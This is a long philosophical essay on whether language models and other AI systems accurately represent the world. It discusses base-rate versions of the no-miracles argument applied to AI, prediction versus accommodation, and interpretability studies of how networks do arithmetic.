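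When a model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning is more likely to produce the answer, although the written steps do not always determine the conclusion. An immediate answer such as "Caracas" can be traced to people who knew Venezuela's capital and wrote it down. The truth therefore helped to shape the model even when training rewarded something else.

### Appropriate text

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, denies that tracking truth is one of a language model's functions. He treats language models as models in the scientific sense, comparable to maps, and argues that norms of use determine what a model represents. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon even if a tourist uses it to navigate Brussels. A language model's makers set its norms when they filter the training text and fine-tune the model. In his view, the model represents a class of appropriate text.

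A conversation with a chatbot is then a kind of fiction, in which the user imagines an exchange and the model supplies the lines. Invented facts are not a defect in such a fiction. Someone who takes the lines as direct descriptions of the world is misusing the model, like the tourist in Brussels. People can still use the text for practical purposes, as engineers use an imagined bridge to build a real one.

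Ruyant gives three reasons, which he accepts are debatable, for denying that language models represent the world directly. Many tokens are word fragments that stand for nothing in the world. Developers train the models on text, not on direct data about the world. Developers also call them language models, not world models.

None of these reasons is strong. The letters in "Caracas" don't stand for parts of the city, but the word still refers to it. A historian can describe Napoleon's battles although she knows them only from texts. The name is weak evidence of what the makers train a system to do.

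Truth can also be part of what makes an output "appropriate", since Ruyant includes factual constraints among those that shape the class. If a company trains its model to avoid false answers, a false answer about Venezuela is inappropriate by the company's norms. His view fits better with a model trained only on next-word prediction, for which a common mistake can be the right continuation.

### Exploited structural correspondence

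Williams looks for the answer inside the models. A structural correspondence is a mapping that preserves relations, as a street map preserves the relative positions of streets. Researchers have found such correspondences in language models using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activations. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to recover geographic locations, and others use them to look for differences between a model's activations for true and false statements.

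A correspondence alone proves little, because almost anything corresponds to something. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore counts a correspondence only if the system exploits it. The system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the match with the outside world must help explain the system's success at its task.

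There is some evidence of the required sensitivity. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to an internal state. When they added the same list to the state for "China", the model moved towards "Beijing". But across the countries they tried, adding the list had no effect in 37% of cases.

It is harder to show that a model succeeds because its internal states match the world, since states that match geography usually also match the way people write about it. Williams proposes testing cases where the two differ. For example, writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could shift a model's internal states towards the true country-capital pairs, then towards the most common word pairs, and see which change improves performance more.

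Yida Chen and colleagues carried out part of this test. When they pushed a model's internal states away from a city's true coordinates, it became worse at naming the city's country. They did not compare this effect with that of word patterns. They also scored answers by whether they were true. Williams thinks they should have scored them by how probable they were as text, because the models had been trained only to predict the next word.

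Even next-word prediction can lead a network to keep track of facts. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the contents of the board's 64 squares from the network with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered this internal record, the predicted moves changed to match. Training rewarded only predicting the next move, but the record of the board helped the network do that.

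Suppose that, in Williams's experiment, one change makes a model answer "Canberra" and another makes it answer "Sydney". The first change is an improvement if the model's task is to give true answers, but the second may be an improvement if its task is to predict what people write. Two models with identical weights but different histories could therefore represent different things.

### A network assembled by chance

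Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact duplicate of a person. In an AI version, suppose a fault scrambles a computer's memory and the resulting bits happen to match the weights of a well-trained language model. If the model has a billion 16-bit weights, the chance of this is one in 2^(16 billion), a number with about 4.8 billion digits.

Suppose a network has the same weights as a trained one purely by chance. It gives the same response to every question, so it has the same expected accuracy for any distribution of questions. Its parts also contribute to its answers in the same way, so they have the same causal-role functions. But no process selected its weights, so it has no selected function. It therefore does not malfunction if it says that Sydney is Australia's capital, even though the answer is false.

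Shea accepts a similar result for simple systems. If an earthquake in a workshop assembled his device, and a second accident reset it to go to 12 instead of 10, 12 would not be the wrong place. Once the device has recharged at 10 a few times, it begins to have a function that it can fail to perform. Egan counts this as an advantage over theories that require an evolutionary history.

A network with fixed weights can't gain a function in this way, because it learns nothing from its answers. It could be right a million times without any process stabilising what it does. If hospitals kept and copied it because its answers were right, that might amount to selection, though among whole systems rather than among weights.

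The trained network and the chance network both print 85 for 27 + 58 by the same calculation, and the origin of their weights makes no difference to what the weights cause. If accuracy is a disposition or an inner procedure that explains the trained network's answer, it explains the chance network's answer equally well. Anyone who identifies accuracy with a selected function has to say that only the trained network is accurate, although both would get the same questions right.

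Millikan argues that a swamp creature doesn't belong to the human species, because the species is defined by its history. What we know about humans would therefore hold for the creature only by accident. Shea objects that it would still fall off a cliff as a human does, because gravity doesn't depend on ancestry. A network's outputs don't depend on its ancestry either. A tester who knew that the two sets of weights were identical could apply the trained network's test results to the copy.

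Selection explains why an accurate network exists, which the disposition does not. Training produced one of these networks, while the other arose by chance. A selected function also gives us a reason to call some of the trained network's errors failures. Neither point requires accuracy to be a selected function. Training can explain why a network is accurate, just as a factory can explain why a glass is fragile.

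History matters more to whether the answers track the facts. If Venezuela had moved its capital to Maracaibo in 1990, the trained network would very probably have answered "Maracaibo", but the chance network would still have answered "Caracas", since nothing connects its weights with Venezuela. The chance network is accurate about capitals, including those nobody asks about, but only because its weights happen to match the world. Its sums can't be tested this way, because 27 + 58 could not have been anything but 85.

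## Inferring inner accuracy from predictive success

Users normally see only an AI system's answers, but they might infer that a very successful system must contain something that matches the facts, as even the chance network does. If that inference is sound, correct outputs are evidence of an underlying property, as the robust-property view requires.

Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of reasoning for decades. Scientific realists believe that successful theories are at least approximately true. Putnam defended realism with the no-miracles argument, saying that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were badly wrong. For example, general relativity predicted that the Sun would bend starlight, and Arthur Eddington's expedition later confirmed the prediction. If gravity were nothing like the theory describes, this agreement would be an astonishing coincidence.

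### Why one successful theory proves little

Applied to a single theory, the argument runs:

1. If the theory is approximately true, it will probably succeed.
2. If it is not approximately true, it will probably fail.
3. So if it succeeds, it is probably approximately true.

A theory's predictive success isn't enough to show that it is probably true. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed theories are approximately true, and that 90% of the true theories succeed but only 10% of the false ones do. Then 9 true theories and 99 false ones succeed, so a successful theory has a 9 in 108 chance of being true, or about 8%. Someone who infers truth from success while ignoring how rare true theories are commits the base-rate fallacy. A doctor makes the same mistake if she treats a positive test for a very rare disease as near proof that the patient has it.

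Magnus and Callender, in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, bring this charge against both sides. Opponents of realism point to the many successful theories of the past that turned out to be false, but they too need a base rate before they can draw conclusions about today's theories. Agreeing on success rates would not settle the dispute, because a realist who assumes that half of all proposed theories are true gets a 90% chance that a successful theory is true from the same rates that gave 8% above.

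Realists have replied that scientific theories are not picked at random. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the base rate charge assumes random sampling from a population of theories. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) adds that realists defend only a small group of well-established theories. Both points are fair, but a sceptic can still ask what share of the well-established theories are true.

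### Using the success rate of a whole field

Some defenders of the argument estimate the base rate from how often theories in a field succeed. Let h be the probability that a true theory succeeds, l the probability that a false one does, and s the share of all theories in the field that succeed. If p is the share that are true, then

s = h × p + l × (1 − p), so p = (s − l) / (h − l)

This p is the prior, the probability that a theory is true before anyone knows whether it succeeds. The posterior is the probability that it is true given that it succeeded:

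posterior = h × p / s

Suppose 90% of true theories succeed (h = 0.9), 10% of false theories succeed (l = 0.1), and 30% of all theories succeed (s = 0.3). The prior probability that a theory is true is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, and the posterior probability for a successful theory is 0.9 × 0.25/0.3 = 0.75. In a field of 1,000 theories, 250 are true and 225 of those succeed, along with 75 of the 750 false ones. So three in four successful theories are true, even though most theories in the field fail.

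The advantage of this version is that scientists can find s by counting how many of a field's theories made successful predictions, without first agreeing on which of them are true.

### From true theories to accurate systems

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel extended the argument in 2024 to AI systems that scientists use to make predictions. They replaced "the theory is approximately true" with "the system accurately represents its target", where the target is whatever the task is about. The rest of the reasoning stays the same. Accurate systems usually succeed and inaccurate ones usually fail, so a successful system is probably accurate.

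Representational accuracy, called "inner accuracy" here, concerns how well something inside the system matches the world. Tests measure expected accuracy, which concerns the system's outputs.

The wording had to change because a theory consists of statements, which can be true or false, and a neural network doesn't obviously contain any. Rowbottom and colleagues treat truth as one of several kinds of accurate representation. A map can be accurate, for example, though nobody would call it true, and many philosophers already think of scientific theories as collections of models rather than lists of sentences.

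Some philosophers also hold that nothing represents anything unless a person intends it to. Ronald Giere gave two reasons. Any two things are similar in some respect, so somebody has to choose which similarities matter. Similarity also runs both ways, but representation doesn't, since a portrait represents its sitter without the sitter representing it. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that an internal state can be about something without anyone intending it to be, and they cite theories such as Shea's to explain how.

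Finally, a network has no separate part that we could call its theory, but scientists don't get predictions from a theory alone either. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out the position of an unseen planet, Neptune. Besides Newton's law of gravitation, he needed estimates of the planets' masses, treated the planets as points, and assumed that only one unseen planet was responsible. He also estimated its distance using the Titius–Bode law, a numerical rule that fits some planets and not others, so this famous success depended partly on a bad assumption. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that a success supports the accuracy of everything used to make the prediction, taken together, and they apply the same standard to everything inside a network that helps produce its outputs.

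Their main case is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In CASP14, a competition that compares predicted shapes with ones measured in the laboratory, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. In its first stage, AlphaFold 2 compares the sequence with those of related proteins and produces a rough hypothesis about which parts of the protein lie close together. In its second stage, it turns the hypothesis into positions for the backbone and side chains and refines them repeatedly.

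If the hypotheses were systematically wrong, and put parts of the protein at geometrically impossible distances, AlphaFold 2 would be unlikely to get within an ångström of the right shape. Rowbottom and colleagues therefore think it natural to suppose that h is high and l is low for systems of this kind, though they give no figures for either. They also accept that the argument shows only *that* AlphaFold 2 represents proteins accurately, not how it does so.

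They claim only that the argument is as good as the one for scientific theories, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. An opponent of realism could use the same link to weaken the argument for scientific theories. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, describe the outputs of machine learning as "naked predictions", numbers with no account of what exists. If such systems can succeed with nothing true inside them, success is weaker evidence of truth in physics as well.

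### How often inaccurate systems succeed

The most important figure is l, the success rate of inaccurate systems. Throughout the table, accurate systems succeed 90% of the time and 30% of all systems succeed.

| Inaccurate systems that succeed | Prior share of accurate systems | Share of accurate systems among the successful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 18% | 17% | 50% |
| 25% | 8% | 23% |
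| 30% | 0% | 0% |

Raising l, the success rate of inaccurate systems, from 10% to 25% would make a strong argument weak, even though the premise that inaccurate systems usually fail would still be true. Of 1,000 systems, about 77 would now be accurate, and 69 of those would succeed, along with 231 inaccurate systems.

The posterior is also very sensitive to the count of successes. If a researcher got the 30% from a sample of 100 systems, its standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. With l at 25%, lowering s by one standard error reduces the posterior from 23% to about 2%, and raising s by the same amount increases it to about 38%.

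The count may also be biased, because people publish successes more often than failures. Suppose developers train 1,000 systems and 300 succeed, but they publish only those 300 and 100 of the failures. Someone who relies on the published record will put s at 75%, when it is really 30%. With h at 90% and l at 10%, she will calculate that a successful system has a 97.5% chance of being accurate inside, when the right figure is 75%. The result, like any accuracy figure, depends on the choice of reference class.

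To measure l directly, researchers would have to know which systems are inaccurate inside, which is what they were using the argument to find out. The Covid program that used the space above patients' shoulders did very well on test images. Any program that relied on the same difference between the image collections would too, so l is high on a test like that. AlphaFold 2 faces a harder test because it has to place a great many atoms, which a crude shortcut for separating two classes of image won't do.

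Dividing systems into accurate and inaccurate ones is also too simple. Sullivan, a philosopher of science, points out that machine learning models can rely on relationships very different from those in the system they model, such as loose correlations instead of causes. On her account, a network that identifies skin cancer processes resized and altered pictures as arrays of coloured pixels, which is not how a dermatologist sees a mole. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that deep learning models do represent their targets but are best understood as highly idealised. Physicists often treat gas molecules as tiny hard balls, which they aren't, and still predict the gas's pressure well. If a network can succeed in this way, its success is evidence that it roughly matches the world but tells us little about the details.

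### Only the successful survive

Bas van Fraassen, a leading opponent of realism, argued that we can explain the success of science without supposing that its theories are true. Scientists drop theories that fail, so the ones still in use are bound to be successful. AI developers select even more strictly, because they adjust a network's weights in training and also discard whole networks that do badly on tests.

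Jarrett Leplin answered with a comparison to tennis. Wimbledon's tough qualifying rounds explain why the tournament ends up with great players in the final, but they don't explain why these two people are great. Their technique, fitness and judgment explain that. A player who boycotts Wimbledon may be just as good, for the same sort of reasons, without having gone through the qualifying rounds.

Rowbottom and colleagues apply this to AlphaFold 2. Training explains how we got a successful program, but its success today depends on its present state. Like the chance network, it would perform just as well if it had come into existence fully formed.

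The reply works only if the success isn't luck. Suppose 1,000 programs answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. On average, about one of them will get all ten right. If a developer keeps that program, its perfect record is due entirely to selection and not to anything inside the program. But the program probably won't repeat that record on the next ten questions, whereas AlphaFold 2 does well on proteins that played no part in its selection.

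Even when luck is ruled out, Leplin's reply shows less than realists want. It supports the claim that every reliably successful system has something inside that explains its success, but not that this is the same thing in each system. One finalist may win with her serve and the other with her stamina. Similarly, the carrying machine and the full-table machine both pass any test on two-digit sums, but for different internal reasons.

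### Quasi-representations

*Explaining AI's successes* (Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel, 2026) revises the argument to support a weaker conclusion, that predictive success is evidence only of quasi-representations. These are things inside a system that would count as representations if they were about something.

The difference matters for systems like the chance network, which on Shea's theory represents nothing at first but could still have quasi-representations. Such systems pose a difficulty for the 2024 argument because Rowbottom and colleagues used theories like Shea's to show that a network can represent things, but also said that accurate representation would explain AlphaFold 2's success even if the program had no history.

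Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel think the new argument is more plausible because its conclusion is weaker. Every system that accurately represents its target also quasi-represents it, so a system is at least as likely to quasi-represent its target as to represent it accurately. They add that even people who reject realism can accept quasi-representations, because the term can have a very minimal meaning.

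They illustrate the idea with GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) describes how GraphCast uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours ago to calculate the state six hours ahead. It transfers the data from a latitude-longitude grid to a mesh of points on a sphere, updates them in 16 layers and transfers them back. It learned this from records of past weather. According to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026), GraphCast beat the best conventional forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 targets in 2023 and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. This success would be hard to explain if nothing inside GraphCast corresponded to winds, pressure or storms, and *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025)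 reports physical features in its internal activations.

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend the argument against two objections, that it is underspecified and that it is trivial. Weather models illustrate the first objection. A forecast can be right about some features of the atmosphere and wrong about others, so saying that a model "quasi-represents the weather" leaves open what the match consists of. Springer Nature Communities' *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* describes this problem in GenCast, another AI weather model. At the scale of typhoons and large areas of high and low pressure, GenCast's forecasts spread out over time much as the real atmosphere does. Below about 400 kilometres, energy builds up where it should drain away, until the pattern looks like random noise.

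Good scores can hide such faults. Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* that standard measures, such as typical error size, give little information about whether a model reproduces the physical structure of dangerous weather. Live in the Future reports that Zhongwei Zhang and Sebastian Engelke tested five AI models, including GraphCast, on record-breaking weather, and that the models did badly.

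A defender can narrow the claim, as selective realists do when they believe only in the parts of a theory that were responsible for its success. On this view, GraphCast's record is evidence that the model matches the features of the atmosphere on which its successful forecasts depended, but not that it matches anything else. This narrower conclusion is also easier to test, because a forecaster can say in advance which failures would count against it.

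The charge of triviality is that a match of some kind is too easy to find, like the one between a frog's brain and distant asteroids. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activations and properties of its target grows with the model's size. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) similarly warns against stretching the concept of scientific representation until it covers any ordinary network. To avoid this, it looks at how developers design a network. If they build in a constraint because of what they know about the target, that part of the network's structure has a meaning that a chance correlation lacks. AlphaFold 2's design, for instance, reflects the rule that the distance between two points can't exceed the length of a detour through a third.

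Another answer is to count only matches that help produce the correct outputs, as Williams also requires. That rules out correlations that play no part in producing those outputs, but it doesn't rule out the full-table machine. The machine's entry for 27 + 58 matches the sum and produces the correct output, so it is a quasi-representation on an undemanding reading of the term. A defender of the summary view could accept 10,000 such entries without giving up that view. Weakening the requirements for a quasi-representation therefore makes the inference from success safer, but also makes it less useful to the robust-property view.

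### Prediction and accommodation

Realists have usually given most weight to novel predictions. If someone builds a theory to fit certain data, its fit with those data is no surprise. Roger White says that such a theory accommodates the data, and he reserves "predicts" for data the theory wasn't built to fit. People in machine learning call every output a prediction, even when the question was in the training set.

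Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, ask how many correct outputs are predictions in White's sense. They say a model accommodates a case if training selected it to give that output for that input. To explain what training selects for, they use Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If it shows five evenly spaced black bars, a much shorter description is enough, and the pattern is real because it allows that shorter description. They think training selects a model for patterns and not for single inputs, so a correct output is an accommodation to the extent that the input shows patterns from the training data.

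Researchers trained a small image network to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using patches of tissue from one Dutch hospital. They measured the probability that the network ranks a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect network. The network scored 0.98 on new slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently.

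By their criterion, the correct answers at the first hospital are pure accommodations, even for patches that were not in the training data, because those patches share all their patterns with the training data. The answers at the second hospital are a mixture, because those patches share the patterns of cancer with the training data but have different patterns of staining. A pure prediction would need an input that shares no patterns with the training data, and a correct answer for such an input would be a fluke.

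To place outputs between the two extremes, Pizzochero and Ratti compare inputs as the network represents them just before it decides. Each input is then a list of 512 numbers, which they rescale to length 1. The prediction score is

S = (average distance to the k nearest training inputs) / √2

A score of 0 means the input matches training inputs, and 1 means it is as different from them as possible. With k = 10, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. The network was also less confident on inputs with higher scores. So it did worse on less familiar cases, where a success would have been most impressive.

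They found similarly low scores for ESM-2, a much larger model that treats proteins like text. They took 300 proteins that had entered a database in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ended, although a protein new to the database can still closely resemble older ones. They hid 15% of the amino acids and had the model predict them. The median score for its 5,583 correct answers was between 0.16 and 0.22, depending on k.

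These scores are hard to interpret, however, because the distances depend on what the network has learned. Training teaches it to place cancerous patches close together and healthy ones elsewhere. If it learned to do this perfectly and to ignore staining, every cancerous patch from any hospital would be placed at the same point. The score would be 0, and all the network's correct answers would count as accommodations. A low score may therefore mean that the network has found the right pattern, so it doesn't show that the new patches looked much like the old ones.

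Pizzochero and Ratti use their results to pose a dilemma for defenders of the AI argument. If "success" means novel prediction in the strict sense, AI systems almost never succeed, and the premise that accurate systems usually succeed is false. If "success" includes correct outputs on unfamiliar inputs, most of these outputs are still accommodations. Training explains them, so they would not be miraculous even if the system had no inner accuracy.

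The strict reading does seem too demanding, and Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel exclude only success on items in the training set. The other half of the dilemma is less convincing. Training on slides from the first hospital explains why the network does well there. It can explain success at the second hospital only if the network learned something that the two hospitals' slides share, which is close to what the argument was meant to establish. Leplin's point about tennis applies again here. Pizzochero and Ratti themselves say that success under such a shift should raise our confidence that the model has captured the patterns of cancer.

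They also contrast networks with general relativity, which Einstein based partly on principles that didn't come from the data it explains. In their view, the constraints on machine learning models are generic, so nearly everything a model gets right comes from its training data. AlphaFold 2 is a partial exception, because its designers built in geometry and the knowledge that related proteins fold in similar ways.

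A test at a second hospital is stronger evidence of inner accuracy than another test at the first, because it lowers l. In the earlier case, 300 of 1,000 systems succeeded, 69 of them accurate inside and 231 not. Suppose all 300 are then tested on slides from another hospital, and 80% of the accurate systems pass but only 5% of the others, since most shortcuts depended on the first hospital's staining. About 55 accurate systems and 12 inaccurate ones remain, so the share of accurate systems rises from 23% to about 83%. Another thousand slides from the first hospital would have removed hardly any of the 231.

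The 5% is still a guess. Data from two hospitals can share a misleading feature, for example if pathologists at both were more likely to cut or mark the tissue in a certain way where they suspected cancer. A network that relied on those cuts or marks would pass both tests.

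## How networks produce correct answers

Testing a network on new data can rule out one shortcut at a time, but another may always remain. Researchers can also look inside the network to see whether its correct answers come from one mechanism, as the carrying machine's do, or from many.

### A network that memorised first and generalised later

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in detail how a small network had learned to add. Its task was like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network's numbers ran from 0 to 112 and then started again, so 50 + 80 gave 17.

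There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of such numbers, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, much like the partial-table machine. After about 10,000 passes through the same training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking".

The trained network treats each number as a position on a circle. It represents a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and it does the same for b. It then combines the two using identities from school trigonometry, such as

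cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because the cosine is then 1.

A single circle can leave a very small margin between the correct answer and a wrong one. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

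Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%. The last step of the calculation uses ten quantities, a sine and a cosine for each circle, and without them the network did worse than random guessing.

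This network's correct answers therefore share a basis. Unlike losing a table entry, damaging one circle affects sums throughout the range. Evans expected the same kind of pattern from speakers with shared states.

The researchers also tracked the mechanism during training:

- **Memorisation** lasted for about the first 1,400 passes. The network learned the training pairs without using the circles.
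- **Circuit formation** lasted until about pass 9,400. The answers to the training pairs came to depend more and more on the circles, but the loss on the other pairs barely changed.
- **Cleanup** lasted until about pass 14,000. The network lost what it had memorised, and its answers to the other pairs became correct.

The training included weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. This favoured the circles, because they need smaller weights than memorised answers do. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised.

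The network gave the same correct answers to the training pairs early and late in training, but for different reasons. A list of those answers would not show this change, or that the later network was also right about thousands of pairs that were not in its training data.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric mechanism in an image-generating network that received its numbers as pictures. But the task doesn't determine the mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing only the training settings led networks to add in qualitatively different ways.

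### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

Nanda's network only did addition, whereas language models learn arithmetic along with everything else in their training text and may do it less neatly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed.

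When Llama 3 8B does arithmetic, a few components copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. From about halfway through the network, individual neurons then raise the scores of likely answers. One neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number.

Rules like these can settle an answer together even if none does so alone. For 27 + 58, one rule might favour answers from 80 to 89 and another answers ending in 5, and only 85 fits both.

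The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this sort. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. On problems the model got wrong, the relevant neurons gave the correct answer a little less total support than on problems it got right. A lack of rules did not cause these mistakes, since the problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons.

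Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", something between an algorithm and memorised answers. They also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through training and found that the rules built up gradually. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, whereas in Nanda's network the circles had replaced memorised sums.

Each correct answer depends on several rules, and each rule contributes to many answers. The answers of a model like this therefore have more in common than those of the full-table machine, but no single procedure, such as carrying, produces them all. If the model is 95% accurate, that figure reflects how well its many rules happen to overlap.

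This conclusion has two limitations. The researchers chose the categories of rule themselves, as they acknowledge, and might have missed a pattern that people don't find natural. The models also processed a number such as 226 as a single token, so they had no separate digits to carry between. A model that processes one digit at a time might add differently.

### Addition in later studies

In 2025, Anthropic published two papers that traced calculations inside its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and cautioned that its method reveals only part of what happens. According to a review of one paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model added numbers using learned heuristics and features that work like entries in a lookup table. One such feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers ending in 5.

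This feature applies to 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and every other sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. A complete table of last digits needs only 100 entries, compared with 10,000 for the full-table machine. The table gives only the last digit of each sum, so the model must get the other digits another way.

More recent work has found a mechanism that serves several tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model first computed 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it used for other additions, rather than adding on a circle of 12 months, as the researchers had expected it might. They traced this step to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, and divided them into groups that each track the sum with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. If one group indicates that a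 sum is odd and another that it is a multiple of 5, together they show that it ends in 5.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general mechanism like this gives us a reason to trust the model on additions it has not seen before, as long as the model keeps using the mechanism and the mechanism keeps controlling the output. It also warns against calling the mechanism *the* addition circuit, because it consists of several parallel calculations, each ambiguous without the others.

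The disagreement between "one mechanism" and "many heuristics" is less sharp than it looks, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could implement a rule of thumb or be one part of a general method for adding on circles. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that such neurons mostly follow the same rules whether a problem appears in symbols, words or computer code, though less consistently for division. The heuristics are therefore more general than memorised phrases.

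A calculation can also look messy because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Earlier work had suggested that networks learn clock-style multiplication by a much less tidy method than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. Analysis with a tool suited to multiplication showed that the network was converting products into sums, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

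There are also reasons for caution in the other direction. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that models good at ordinary addition did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A, which the carrying machine could never do. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) adds that carrying is still difficult even for leading reasoning models, which write out their steps. Because adding long numbers requires carrying, the paper questions whether the circuits found so far are what the models rely on or only a side part of the calculation.

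A model's errors provide some evidence about how it produces answers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that a model's main kind of error was to add the digits in a column correctly but use a carry that was one too small or one too large. These errors left a different pattern in the model's internal activations from other errors. An adding machine with its carry disconnected makes the same sort of mistake, whereas random misprints in a table of sums would not tend to be off by exactly one in a single column.

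### Proving accuracy from the mechanism

If a network's answers share a mechanism, it should be possible to prove something about all of them without checking each one. An inspector who wants to prove that an adding machine is right about all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 has to check every pair if she can see only the outputs, because any pair she skips might be the one that fails. If the machine looks up every answer in a table, opening it doesn't help, since each entry is independent of the others.

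The carrying machine is different. In each column it adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases to check. The inspector must then prove that correct columns give a correct sum. Write the numbers as 10a₁ + a₀ and 10b₁ + b₀. If the columns work, then

a₀ + b₀ = 10c + u

a₁ + b₁ + c = 10h + t

where u and t are the printed units and tens, c is the carry between the columns, and h is the hundreds digit. The sum is therefore

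10(a₁ + b₁) + (a₀ + b₀) = 10(a₁ + b₁ + c) + u = 100h + 10t + u

which is what the machine prints. If the machine uses the same part for every column, these 200 checks also cover the million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 networks to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks' average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs was 99.92%.

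The networks worked in two steps. They first gave each number a weight that grew by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of one in the number, so that the largest number dominated. They then copied the number with the most weight to the output.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used this account to varying degrees. A proof has to assume that any part of the network it doesn't explain behaves in the worst possible way. Three of the strategies show the trade-off:

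| Proof strategy | Calculations needed | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Use some of the mechanism | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use much more of the mechanism | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle strategy needs about four million times fewer calculations than checking every input. It uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right about certain simpler lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the full list. The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simplified versions and must allow for the difference between these and the originals.

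A bound of 70.2% means that the network is right on at least 70.2% of inputs, and it may be right on more. Suppose the inspector understands how the carrying machine adds digits but not what its carry does. She can guarantee correct answers only for the 3,025 pairs in which no column reaches ten, so her bound is about 30%, although the machine is always right. The gap reflects what she doesn't know about the machine. Gross and colleagues similarly found tighter bounds when their simplified account was closer to what the network did.

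The main obstacle to proving the networks' accuracy was small irregularities with no pattern that the researchers could describe. These had little effect on the real networks, but a proof that assumes the worst about each irregularity, and about how they combine, may guarantee almost nothing. Some proof strategies guaranteed an accuracy of less than 0.001%.

The method probably cannot yet handle large systems. Gross and colleagues studied single-layer networks and left out components that nearly all language models have. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and recommends compact proofs for judging the quality of explanations of networks. But the studies described above of arithmetic in full-size language models rely on interventions and do not prove accuracy.

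Proving that a network is correct is harder for larger networks, and it also requires a formal definition of the correct answer. Such a definition is easy to give for sums or for the largest of four numbers. But inspecting a network's weights could not prove that it is right about the capital of Venezuela, because the weights don't determine what the capital is.

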